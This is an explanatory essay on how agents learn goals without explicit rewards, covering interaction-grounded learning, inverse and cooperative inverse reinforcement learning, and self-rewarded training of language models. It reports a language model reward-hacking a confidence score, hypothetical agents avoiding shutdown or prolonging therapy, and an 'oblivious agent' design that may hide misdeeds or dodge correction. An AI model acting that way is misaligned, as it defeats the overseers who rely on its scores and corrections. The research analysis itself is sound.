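In the simplest case, the feedback only repeats the context and the action. The clerk reads out the address and the number of the pigeonhole the robot chose. A perfect decoder exists, because anyone who knew the sorting scheme could tell from these words whether the letter was in the right place. But the robot has no way to find that decoder. Suppose some learning algorithm succeeds, and puts letters for the accounts department in pigeonhole 2. If the scheme were changed so that those letters belonged in pigeonhole 5, the clerk would still read out the same words. The algorithm would receive the same data and learn the same policy, which would now be wrong. Knowing that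 random sorting usually fails doesn't help, since that is true under both schemes.

Their other example concerns feedback that does depend on the reward. In one office, the clerk whistles at a success and hums at a failure. In a mirrored office, successes and failures are swapped, and the clerk hums at a success and whistles at a failure. If some placement succeeds 70% of the time in the first office, it succeeds 30% of the time in the second, and the clerk whistles at it 70% of the time in both. A robot that makes the same choices in both offices therefore gets the same data with the same probabilities.

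The robot can't learn which office it is in, however much of this data it collects. In statistical terms, the reward is not *identifiable*. If both offices are equally likely, all policies do equally well on average, just as opposite rewards cancelled out for the robot that explored without a purpose.

To choose between the two offices, the robot needs knowledge that the data doesn't contain, such as the fact that random sorting usually fails. If one pigeonhole in ten is right in the first office, then nine in ten are right in its mirror image, where random sorting would usually succeed. The robot can therefore rule out the mirrored office.

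### Where the direction enters

The 2022 paper also deals with feedback that contains traces of the action, on which the original method can fail badly. Suppose the learner tries to guess a number from one to ten, and the feedback is its own guess if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right. The best policy gets all ten replies equally often, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 whatever decoder the learner uses. But a learner that always guesses 1 and treats the reply "1" as success gets that reply 90% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so this useless policy scores 0.8.

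The newer method therefore trains two functions for each action, one to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback. The two functions should agree on contexts and feedback that occurred together, and disagree on pairs made by shuffling. Once the action is fixed, only the latent reward connects the context to the feedback, so this training sorts the feedback into successes and failures but doesn't determine which group is which.

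To settle that, the designer supplies a baseline policy for each action and says whether that policy succeeds more or less than half the time when it takes the action. If the baseline succeeds less than half the time but the decoder gives it a success rate above one half, the algorithm swaps the decoder's ones and zeros. This one-line comparison alone sets the direction of the signal, so reversing it would make the learner pursue failure as skillfully as it would have pursued success.

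The designer must know which kind of baseline she has. A policy that is either always right or always wrong is useless for this purpose if she doesn't know which.

Better statistical methods don't remove this requirement. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, look for a decoder whose output accounts for all the connection between the feedback and what the learner saw and did. They measure that connection by mutual information, which doesn't change when the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped. A decoder and its opposite can therefore score equally well, so they choose the one under which the policy that gathered the data succeeded less than half the time.

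Their method copes better with noise than the 2021 method. With clean feedback, both reached about 82% accuracy in the digit task. When the researchers replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the feedback with misleading pictures, theirs did better at all three levels. With 10% noise, its average accuracy was between 65% and 74%, depending on the kind of noise, but results varied widely from run to run.

Defenders of the approach can reply that it requires very little prior knowledge. The designer needs to know only that a robot sorting at random would usually be wrong, not where letters go or what a whistle means. That assumption probably holds for most tasks people automate, but it often fails for tasks that consist of avoiding something. If nearly every action is harmless and a few are disastrous, as in the shredder case, a designer who relies on that assumption gets the opposite of what she wants.

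### Reading a simulated brain

Brain-computer interfaces suit such methods because engineers usually have to train them on many labelled recordings. Xie, Saran and colleagues simulated an interface in which a learner tries to identify whether a person is imagining a 7, 8 or 9. The learner receives a pattern of brain activity as context and displays a number. The person sees the number and judges whether it matches the one they imagined. The learner's feedback is a second pattern of brain activity, which mixes the person's perception of the number with their judgement. The learner's action, the number it displays, therefore affects the feedback, which violates an assumption of the 2021 method.

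| Noise | Accuracy of the 2021 method | Accuracy of the 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 64.3% |

The older method did no better than chance. The newer one learned to read the judgement without any labelled examples.

However, the test used signals from a simulator based on real brain scans, not from human participants, and the researchers built the feedback from perception and judgement alone. In a real brain, traces of the number the person had imagined might persist into the feedback. The feedback would then depend on the context as well as the action, which the newer method doesn't allow.

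The researchers also tried both methods on 271 ordinary classification datasets, where the feedback consisted of the learner's guess and whether it was right. A learner that saw the reward averaged 58% accuracy. The 2022 method averaged 36%, and the 2021 method averaged 16%, which was worse than always giving the same answer. On the 83 largest datasets, the 2022 method reached 50%, so a lack of data probably caused much of its shortfall. All the datasets had at least three possible answers, none correct more than half the time, which ensured that random guessing was a bad policy.

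### When people react differently

If one clerk whistles at success and another whistles at failure, no single decoder works for both. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, solve this by having the learner try to infer, from the person and the reaction, which action it took.

Suppose the robot places a letter at random in one of ten pigeonholes. After the sound that means success, only that pigeonhole can be correct, so its probability rises from 10% to 100%. After the sound that means failure, the other nine are still possible, at about 11% each. For each clerk, the robot can therefore treat the more informative sound as success. With two pigeonholes, both sounds are equally informative, so the method fails, as before.

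In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the words meant "good" and half meant "bad", but half the users had the two meanings reversed. The learner correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

Real users are often indifferent, though. They ignore most of what a website recommends, so anger can be as rare as delight, and both are informative. Maghakian and colleagues tested a learner with two latent states on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. It learned to provoke people, increasing dislikes by about 34% compared with the service's hand-built reward (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%).

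The researchers fixed this by adding a third state for indifference and telling the learner that certain reactions are definitely negative. It then performed about as well as the hand-built reward. In a related simulation of news recommendation on Facebook, they used the "angry" reaction as the definitely negative signal. When good and bad outcomes were both rare, knowing that random choice usually fails was no longer enough, and a person had to label at least one reaction.

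Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, proved that learning from such personal reactions can work with two latent states if the success rates of all the actions in a given context add up to less than half the number of actions, and at least one action succeeds often enough. When one pigeonhole is the right answer, the success rates add up to 1. This meets the first condition for ten pigeonholes, where the sum must be below 5, but not for two, where it must be below 1.

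### One reaction at the end of a conversation

All of these learners get a reaction after every action, but a language model may ask a question, search for information and write several replies before its user responds. In 2026, Zhang, Luo and colleagues extended the method to tasks with many steps and one unlabelled reaction at the end (*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*).

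The longer task requires another piece of prior knowledge. A conversation may reach a point where every possible reply is equally good or equally bad. The user's reaction then doesn't depend on what the learner does, so the learner can't infer anything about the reward from it. The designer must supply the value of such a situation, or the learner can't tell whether to steer towards it or away from it. She might, for instance, assign 0 to any conversation that ends in "I don't know".

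Zhang and colleagues tested their method on about 3,700 short dialogues about booking restaurants and films, where the learner chose a clarifying question and then a booking. The learner eventually chose the correct booking about 95% of the time. In an artificial task where the reaction meant the opposite in 30% of episodes, its success rate approached 70%, compared with a best possible rate of 72.9%. But the learner saw which kind of episode it was in during the artificial task, and a language model had written the wrong choices in the booking test. Real users' reactions are likely to be less consistent.

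Under their guarantee, learning from indirect feedback is also slower. To halve its average shortfall from the best policy, the learner may need about 16 times as many episodes. The factor is about 8 for the single-step method of 2024, and typically about 4 when the reward is visible.

### One bit, or one picture

In many ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, the learner gets one bit at the end of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is much less data than a picture of a digit, but it has a direction, because the learning rule treats 1 as better from the start. The single bit that each unit of the homeostat received also had a direction. The amount of data in the feedback therefore doesn't determine whether it has a direction.

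A success bit is hard to learn from because it rarely changes. If an agent succeeds in one episode out of a thousand, the bit carries only about 0.01 bits of information on average, because the agent can nearly always predict it. Until the first success, a learner that relies on the bit alone has nothing to reinforce. Somebody also has to define success and check for it in every episode, whereas the clerk's humming and whistling require no such work.

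In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave the agent a single observation of the finished task, such as a block in its target position in a simulated manipulation task. The agent gets no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on. It learns from its own attempts to estimate which states are likely to follow each action, and it always chooses actions that seem to make the goal state more likely.

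The agent learned first to move the arm, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the right place. One might have expected it to move at random until it reached the goal by accident. Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear theoretical explanation for why the method explores so well.

The agent found these intermediate skills without being told about them, but a person set its final goal by choosing the picture. An office manager could show the mail robot a picture of letters in the mail room, while the technician could show it a picture of an empty battery. A picture also includes details nobody cares about. If the manager's picture shows a clock at ten past three, the robot can't tell from the picture alone whether the time is part of the task.

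### Reward as evidence

In Interaction-Grounded Learning, the robot's goal is success, and the clerk's whistle is evidence of it. De Font-Reaulx's talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (May 2026) proposes that reward itself works this way in people and animals.

He starts from a conflict between two roles that reward is supposed to play. As a teaching signal, it has to be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth, like the pleasure of sweet food. As the thing we ultimately pursue, it would have to explain why people care about truth or their children. If we identify reward with the simple signals, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. If we identify it with our considered goals instead, we have to explain how anyone learned them, since learning seems to require already having something to optimise.

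De Font-Reaulx answers by separating the two roles. The mind aims at a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*, and reward signals are evidence about it, as light on the retina is evidence about an object's distance. Other evidence counts too, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though no reward signal has changed. An agent that understood that reward signals are only evidence would have no reason to press the button, because it would know that the resulting signal was misleading.

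The proposal fits ordinary learning rules because an agent can update its values from the reward as before. Under standard conditions, those values will converge to the correct ones if the reward for each step equals that step's basic value on average, but not if the reward is consistently too high or too low. In the proposal's example, basic value is healthy eating but the reward signal responds to sugar.

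The problem with the mirrored offices also arises here. Suppose an agent thought pleasure was equally likely to be evidence for basic value or evidence against it. If the two hypotheses predicted the same pleasures, no experience would make either more likely, and the agent would have no reason to seek pleasure or avoid it. It has to start with an assumption about how the signal relates to the value, and de Font-Reaulx's convergence results include one.

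De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. But then it isn't obvious what makes basic value one thing rather than another, or why the agent in his example is aiming at health and getting misleading signals rather than aiming at sugar. In the sorting office, there is a fact about whether the robot has understood the clerk, because the clerk knows where the letters belong, but no one plays that role for an animal.

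## Can an agent work out its purpose by watching people?

The sorting robot could learn from hums and whistles because the clerk already knew where the letters belonged. People who know what they want also show it in what they do. Suppose a courier carried the office mail before the robot arrived. The robot could watch him for a week and try to work out his goal.

Inferring a reward from somebody's behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. The robot could copy the courier instead, but it would fail as soon as somebody locked a door on his route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that an agent that knows the reward may also outperform the person it learned from.

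Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the courier always takes a shortest route to the mail room, his reward for arriving could be 1 or 50. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every route is then equally good. Early methods dealt with this ambiguity by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods mostly assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they take better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. A noisily rational courier with a reward of zero would wander at random, so his regular trips rule that reward out.

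### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards a learner can't rule out even with unlimited data. Two ways of changing a reward are especially hard to detect.

The first is *potential shaping*, which gives every room s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the middle room has a Φ of 10, the others have 0, and γ is 0.9, entering the middle room adds 9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10. If the courier leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so he gains nothing by passing through.

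The second is *redistribution*. Suppose a step east across a slippery floor takes the courier to the mail room half the time and to a stairwell the other half. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as +10 for the mail room and −10 for the stairwell, so a courier that maximizes average reward behaves the same under both.

| What the learner sees, in unlimited amounts | What it still can't determine |
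|---|---|
| Every action a perfectly rational person might take in each state | Anything beyond which actions are best |
| The actions of a noisily rational person in each state | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same Φ, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
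| Error-free choices between clips of any length | The scale of the reward, sometimes more, and rewards for impossible steps |

A person who makes mistakes when choosing between two clips reveals more than one who doesn't, because their error rate shows how much better one clip is, not just which is better. Under the usual formula for noisy choice, a person picks the better clip 73% of the time if the clips' returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. But this works only if people's errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not carry this information.

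If the robot will work in the building where it watched the courier, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because the remaining rewards all lead to the same policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they may show that a delivery is better than waiting and waiting is better than a crash, but not whether a delivery is worth a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a different building. Suppose the floor is dry, so a step east always reaches the mail room. Of the two rewards that fitted the courier's behaviour equally well, one now gives 0 for the step and the other gives 10. A third, with the signs swapped, gives −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of an action change, a reward learned from such data could take any value. This result assumes that the reward can depend on where a step ends, and the problem disappears if the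 reward can depend only on the current state and the action. Watching people in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the learner knows how well the person plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People would put this down to bad planning, rather than conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise can't make that inference.

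Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner trying to infer a person's reward and planning together can't separate them using behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is the *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if p(R) equals the policy the learner has observed.

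Suppose the courier can deliver a letter, wait, or throw it away, and he always delivers it. At least three pairs fit this behavior.

| Reward for delivering, waiting and binning | Planner | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | Take the action with the highest reward | Delivers |
| −1, 0, 1 | Take the action with the lowest reward | Delivers |
| 0, 0, 0 | Deliver, whatever the reward is | Delivers |

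A helpful robot would deliver letters for the first courier and throw them away for the second, while the third wouldn't care what it did. In general, if (p, R) fits, so does the pair in which the person has the opposite reward and gets everything backwards. More observation doesn't help, since the first two couriers would behave alike in every building. Asking them doesn't settle it either, because an answer is just more behaviour, and a courier who gets everything backwards would also say he likes delivering mail.

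When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little code, so the perverse courier is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. They also argue that the true pair is more complicated than a pair like the one in the third row, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and a true description of those people would have to include the fact that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

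The second argument is weaker than the first, because Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and because how simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it. But the first argument is enough to make the learner fail, leaving it in the same position as the robot that couldn't tell an office from its mirror image.

People nonetheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw somebody twice show a preference for a vegetarian café, then had to explain that person's later behaviour. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person had given in to temptation or avoided it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which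 they can't have learned from observation alone.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

If people manage with a few shared assumptions, a machine might too. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people walking around small grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were rational. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and each type also came in a noisy version.

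A neural network had to learn the planner and the rewards together. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. This didn't rule out the perverse solution, so they also assumed that people are close to rational. They built in this second assumption by training the network to imitate a perfect planner before letting it adapt. They then measured how much of the available reward an agent could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

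| How the learner treated people | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| As perfectly rational | 67% |
| As noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned their planning, starting from a rational planner | about 86% |
| Learned their planning from tasks where it knew the reward | 90% |
| Learned their planning with neither kind of help | 3% |

The learner in the last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted a rational person's next action 72% of the time, compared with about 63% for the learner that started from a rational planner. Despite predicting actions better, it had learned almost nothing about what people wanted. It scored the same 2.6% for all twelve types of person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them.

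So one mild assumption made most of the difference. The test suited that assumption, though, since the simulated people were all trying to reach the good squares and mostly succeeded. The flexible network also did worse than an exact planning program when the person was perfectly rational, reaching about 87% against the program's 98%. But the program reached only 9% with a noisily rational person, because it had no way to account for mistakes.

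The harm a wrong assumption about people does depends on how it is wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that tiny, deliberately constructed biases can make the inferred reward arbitrarily bad. They also show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model would reliably produce better inferences.

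A learner can also misjudge what options people had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they had no real chance to assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot becomes confident that they have the opposite reward.

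Irrationality isn't always an obstacle if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole with rewards on either side. A rational person backs away no matter which reward they prefer, so the learner learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is optimistic can tell which one is larger.

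### Means mistaken for ends

Even a sensible choice can mislead a learner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has an AI assistant and chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, eating them is a *terminal* goal, something she wants for itself, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, eating them is an *instrumental* goal, a means to something else, and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

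The usual way of learning from comparisons can't make this distinction because it counts only the rewards inside each clip, while people also consider where the clip ends. Suppose the office manager compares two one-step clips, one with the robot moving towards the mail room and one with it moving away. She prefers the first because it makes a delivery look more likely, but neither clip includes a delivery, so the learner infers that she likes having the robot in that room. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is the *value* of each state plus a constant. With longer clips, the result is a mixture of reward and value.

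Such a mixture can make an agent fail in the three-state world described earlier, where it waits a long time, passes through an unpleasant halfway state and reaches a prize. Suppose the prize gives a reward of 1,000 and the average wait is 100 steps. The halfway state gives a reward of −1, but its value is about 979 higher than that of the waiting state because the prize comes next. If the learned reward is 98% true reward and 2% value, staying in the halfway state earns about 18.6 per step under the learned reward, while going round through the prize averages only about 10. The agent therefore stays in the halfway state and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, when it could have averaged nearly 10.

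Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching a useful state, but it does no harm because the agent loses the bonus when it leaves and loses a little reward on each step it stays. A reward that includes some of a state's value, however, gives the agent that bonus again on every step it stays there.

The mistake is this serious only when the goal is hard to return to and the halfway state is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. A good therapist starts by asking patients to delay washing for a minute and then extends the time. An AI therapist that had learned to value the one-minute delays for their own sake could keep asking for them indefinitely, since a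 cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, an agent rewarded for taking steps towards being switched off might stay on so that it could keep taking them.

The proofs that this mistake leads to the worst possible behaviour apply only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be such a neat mixture. The examples of the therapist and the reluctant shutdown are hypothetical.

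### An agent that is unsure what people want

A robot that correctly infers a person's reward shouldn't adopt it as its own. If it notices that people want coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee, not want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and leaves it uncertain what that reward is.

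They set this up as a game for two players. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches. Because both players gain when the robot understands θ, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to reward teaching or learning separately.

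In one example, the human needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. First she makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better.

- If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9.
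- If she makes one of each, they are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

She does better by giving up 0.02 on her own work to send a clearer message. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary inverse learner assumes that people do the task as well as they can, so it would misread a person who was trying to teach it. In a simulated navigation test with 500 different rewards, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best.

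Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine by recommending "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". Their robot indeed doesn't start out with paperclips as its goal. But the designer still has to specify a good deal:

- *The possible rewards.* If no value of θ concerns noise, the robot can never learn that the manager wants quiet deliveries.
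- *The starting probabilities.* A reward that starts with a probability of zero stays there, whatever the human does.
- *How people act on their wishes.* The robot can't interpret two staples without some idea of how she would behave under each θ. The ideal solution assumes that both players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.
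- *Whose reward counts, and in which direction.* A robot that received the negative of her reward could learn the same facts from the same demonstration, then make whatever she wanted least.

Later work has loosened the third requirement. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve the game, and their method doesn't need the human to be rational. In their larger problems, the human still taught and the robot still understood the human's actions as teaching.

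The game also assumes that the human has a single, unchanging θ and knows what it is. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* questions similar assumptions in the training of language models from human comparisons. People may have no settled view on which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and their preferences can drift as they label examples. A learner that fits a single reward function to their answers will still produce one, even if no stable preference lies behind them.

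### An agent that avoids knowing its purpose

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a stranger arrangement, in which the agent has a goal but does its best not to find out what it is. Such an *oblivious agent* contains a hidden scoring rule. It can get a score for any state it is considering, but it can't look inside the rule, it forgets the score once it has chosen, and it can't delete anything else it knows. Its full objective is

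hidden score − penalty for knowing about the hidden rule

Garcia reasons that if the agent does something its designers dislike, they will explain what it did wrong. The explanation will reveal something about the hidden rule, and the agent will be penalized. To avoid this, a clever enough agent will work out what its designers want and do that. On this argument, the hidden rule could be anything, even something unrelated to the designers' wishes, and a more intelligent agent would behave better because it would understand people better.

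The last step doesn't follow. If the hidden rule is unrelated to what the designers want, the agent learns nothing about the rule by being told what they want. The agent could hear "Don't put letters in the cupboard" without penalty, because it is information about the manager rather than the rule. The mechanism works only if corrections reveal the hidden rule, so either the rule must resemble the designers' wishes or the designers must explain the rule itself each time.

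The argument also relies on the designers noticing nearly everything. Suppose hiding letters in a cupboard has a hidden score of 10 and delivering them has a score of 2. A penalty above 8 deters the robot if the manager always finds out, but the penalty has to exceed 800 if she finds out only one time in a hundred. Garcia is right that some penalty will always be large enough unless the agent is certain to get away with it, but the designer has to choose the penalty beforehand, without knowing how good the agent will be at hiding things.

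A large penalty could lead the robot to avoid hearing from people by staying out of earshot rather than by pleasing them. Garcia applies the same calculation to an agent that tries to stop people from intervening. However, Garcia acknowledges that an agent might do best by changing what its designers want, and leaves that problem to further work. The design was not tested in experiments because Garcia thought no agent yet understood other minds well enough. Garcia also wasn't sure that the design could be applied to language models.

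The oblivious agent and the cooperative robot would react to the same correction in opposite ways. The cooperative robot has a reason to ask for more corrections, because each one is evidence about what it is trying to maximise. The oblivious agent behaves well so that people will leave it alone, and if they stopped correcting it, only the hidden rule would guide it.

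## What do language models do without an outside objective?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of human text, and then usually to follow instructions. A model without an outside objective therefore starts with what it learned from that training, whereas the mail robot started from nothing. Some researchers remove the outside objective during further training to see whether the model can still get better at something like mathematics. Others give a finished model a world to act in but no task, and watch what it does.

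### Confidence as a reward

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program scores them against the known answer, and the learning rule makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that score above average. Somebody has to supply those answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored solutions by the model's own confidence instead.

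At each point in a solution, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For one point in the solution it is

certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the certainty is 0 if all four are equally likely. It is 0.43 if one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others share the rest equally, and 2.08 if one has a probability of 0.97. The average over the whole solution, u, is the solution's reward.

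The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and the learning rule compares them:

A = (u − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a solution more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. The method doesn't use the correct answer, so it can teach mathematics only if the model tends to be more certain when it is right. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

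Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 7,500 math problems. They compared self-certainty with two other rewards, one based on correct answers and one based on a majority vote among the model's answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward in training | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting what code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
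| None (the original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics than models rewarded for correct answers, but better on code, which none of these training runs included. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the self-certainty reward covers the whole solution and not just the final answer, which encouraged the models to explain their reasoning at greater length.

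The model probably learned little new mathematics this way. After only ten updates, covering 1,280 problems, it already scored 81.1% on school maths and 61.8% on competition maths, slightly more than at the end of training. A smaller version of the model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths. Before training, this smaller model had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish, so the training probably got it to use mathematics it already knew.

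### Majority votes and self-set problems

The majority-vote reward comes from *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which a model trains on the same questions it has to answer. It answers each question several times, and solutions that reach the most common answer are rewarded as correct. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, this reward worked almost as well on mathematics as one based on the real answers.

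Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. The right answer will usually win the vote, so training will make it more common. But if the model gives the same wrong answer half the time, training will make that answer more common. Once all the answers agree, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from the question, even if the answer is wrong.

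*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has the model set its own problems, and checks its answers by running code. For example, the model might write a short program and predict what it prints. Running the program gives the right answer even if every prediction was wrong, whereas a vote among the predictions could not. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) groups *Absolute Zero* with systems that generate their own problems but still rely on an explicit standard to filter or optimise them.

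The code runner is therefore an outside check, although nobody had to write down any answers. People designed the programming language, and its rules determine what the program prints regardless of how confident the model is. But the code runner checks only whether an answer is right, not whether the problem was worth setting.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that some models improved even when the reward was random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when it trained on random rewards, and 29.1 points when it trained on correct ones.

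This is surprising because a random reward is as likely to go to a wrong solution as to a right one. For any given solution, A averages zero, so the updates should cancel out. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, which is closer to what one would expect. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a mathematics competition from 2025. The review describes three competing explanations.

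- *Clipping.* The learning rule limits how far one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which is 1.02, but it can reach the lower one, 0.68. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.
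- *Memorised problems.* Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.
- *Model strength.* On this account, the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and random rewards can also help capable models from outside the Qwen family.

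*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Small differences in the prompt could matter, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to details such as an instruction to put the final answer in a box. If a prompt lowers the model's starting score, training can appear to improve its mathematics when it has only taught the model to cope with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried random rewards, and performance collapsed in their set-up.

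All three explanations attribute the gain to something the model already had, because the reward carried no information about which solutions were right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such rewards to measure how much ability a model can reach without that information. In one test, the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, although there was no problem to solve in either case. So before crediting a self-produced reward with an improvement, researchers should repeat the training with random rewards and test the model on problems newer than the model.

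Random feedback can help even when the model's weights don't change. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts verdicts on a model's earlier attempts into its prompt. With random verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B did better than the plain baseline but worse than with majority-vote verdicts. The paper suggests that random verdicts help on hard questions. If a model gets a question wrong nine times out of ten, a random verdict of "wrong" is correct nine times out of ten and prompts the model to reconsider.

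### When self-training collapses

Training on a self-produced reward can also undo its own gains. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the confidence of the model being trained. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. It is a clear case of reward hacking, even though no person or outside test supplied the reward. Training stayed stable in the same test when the scorer was updated along with the model.

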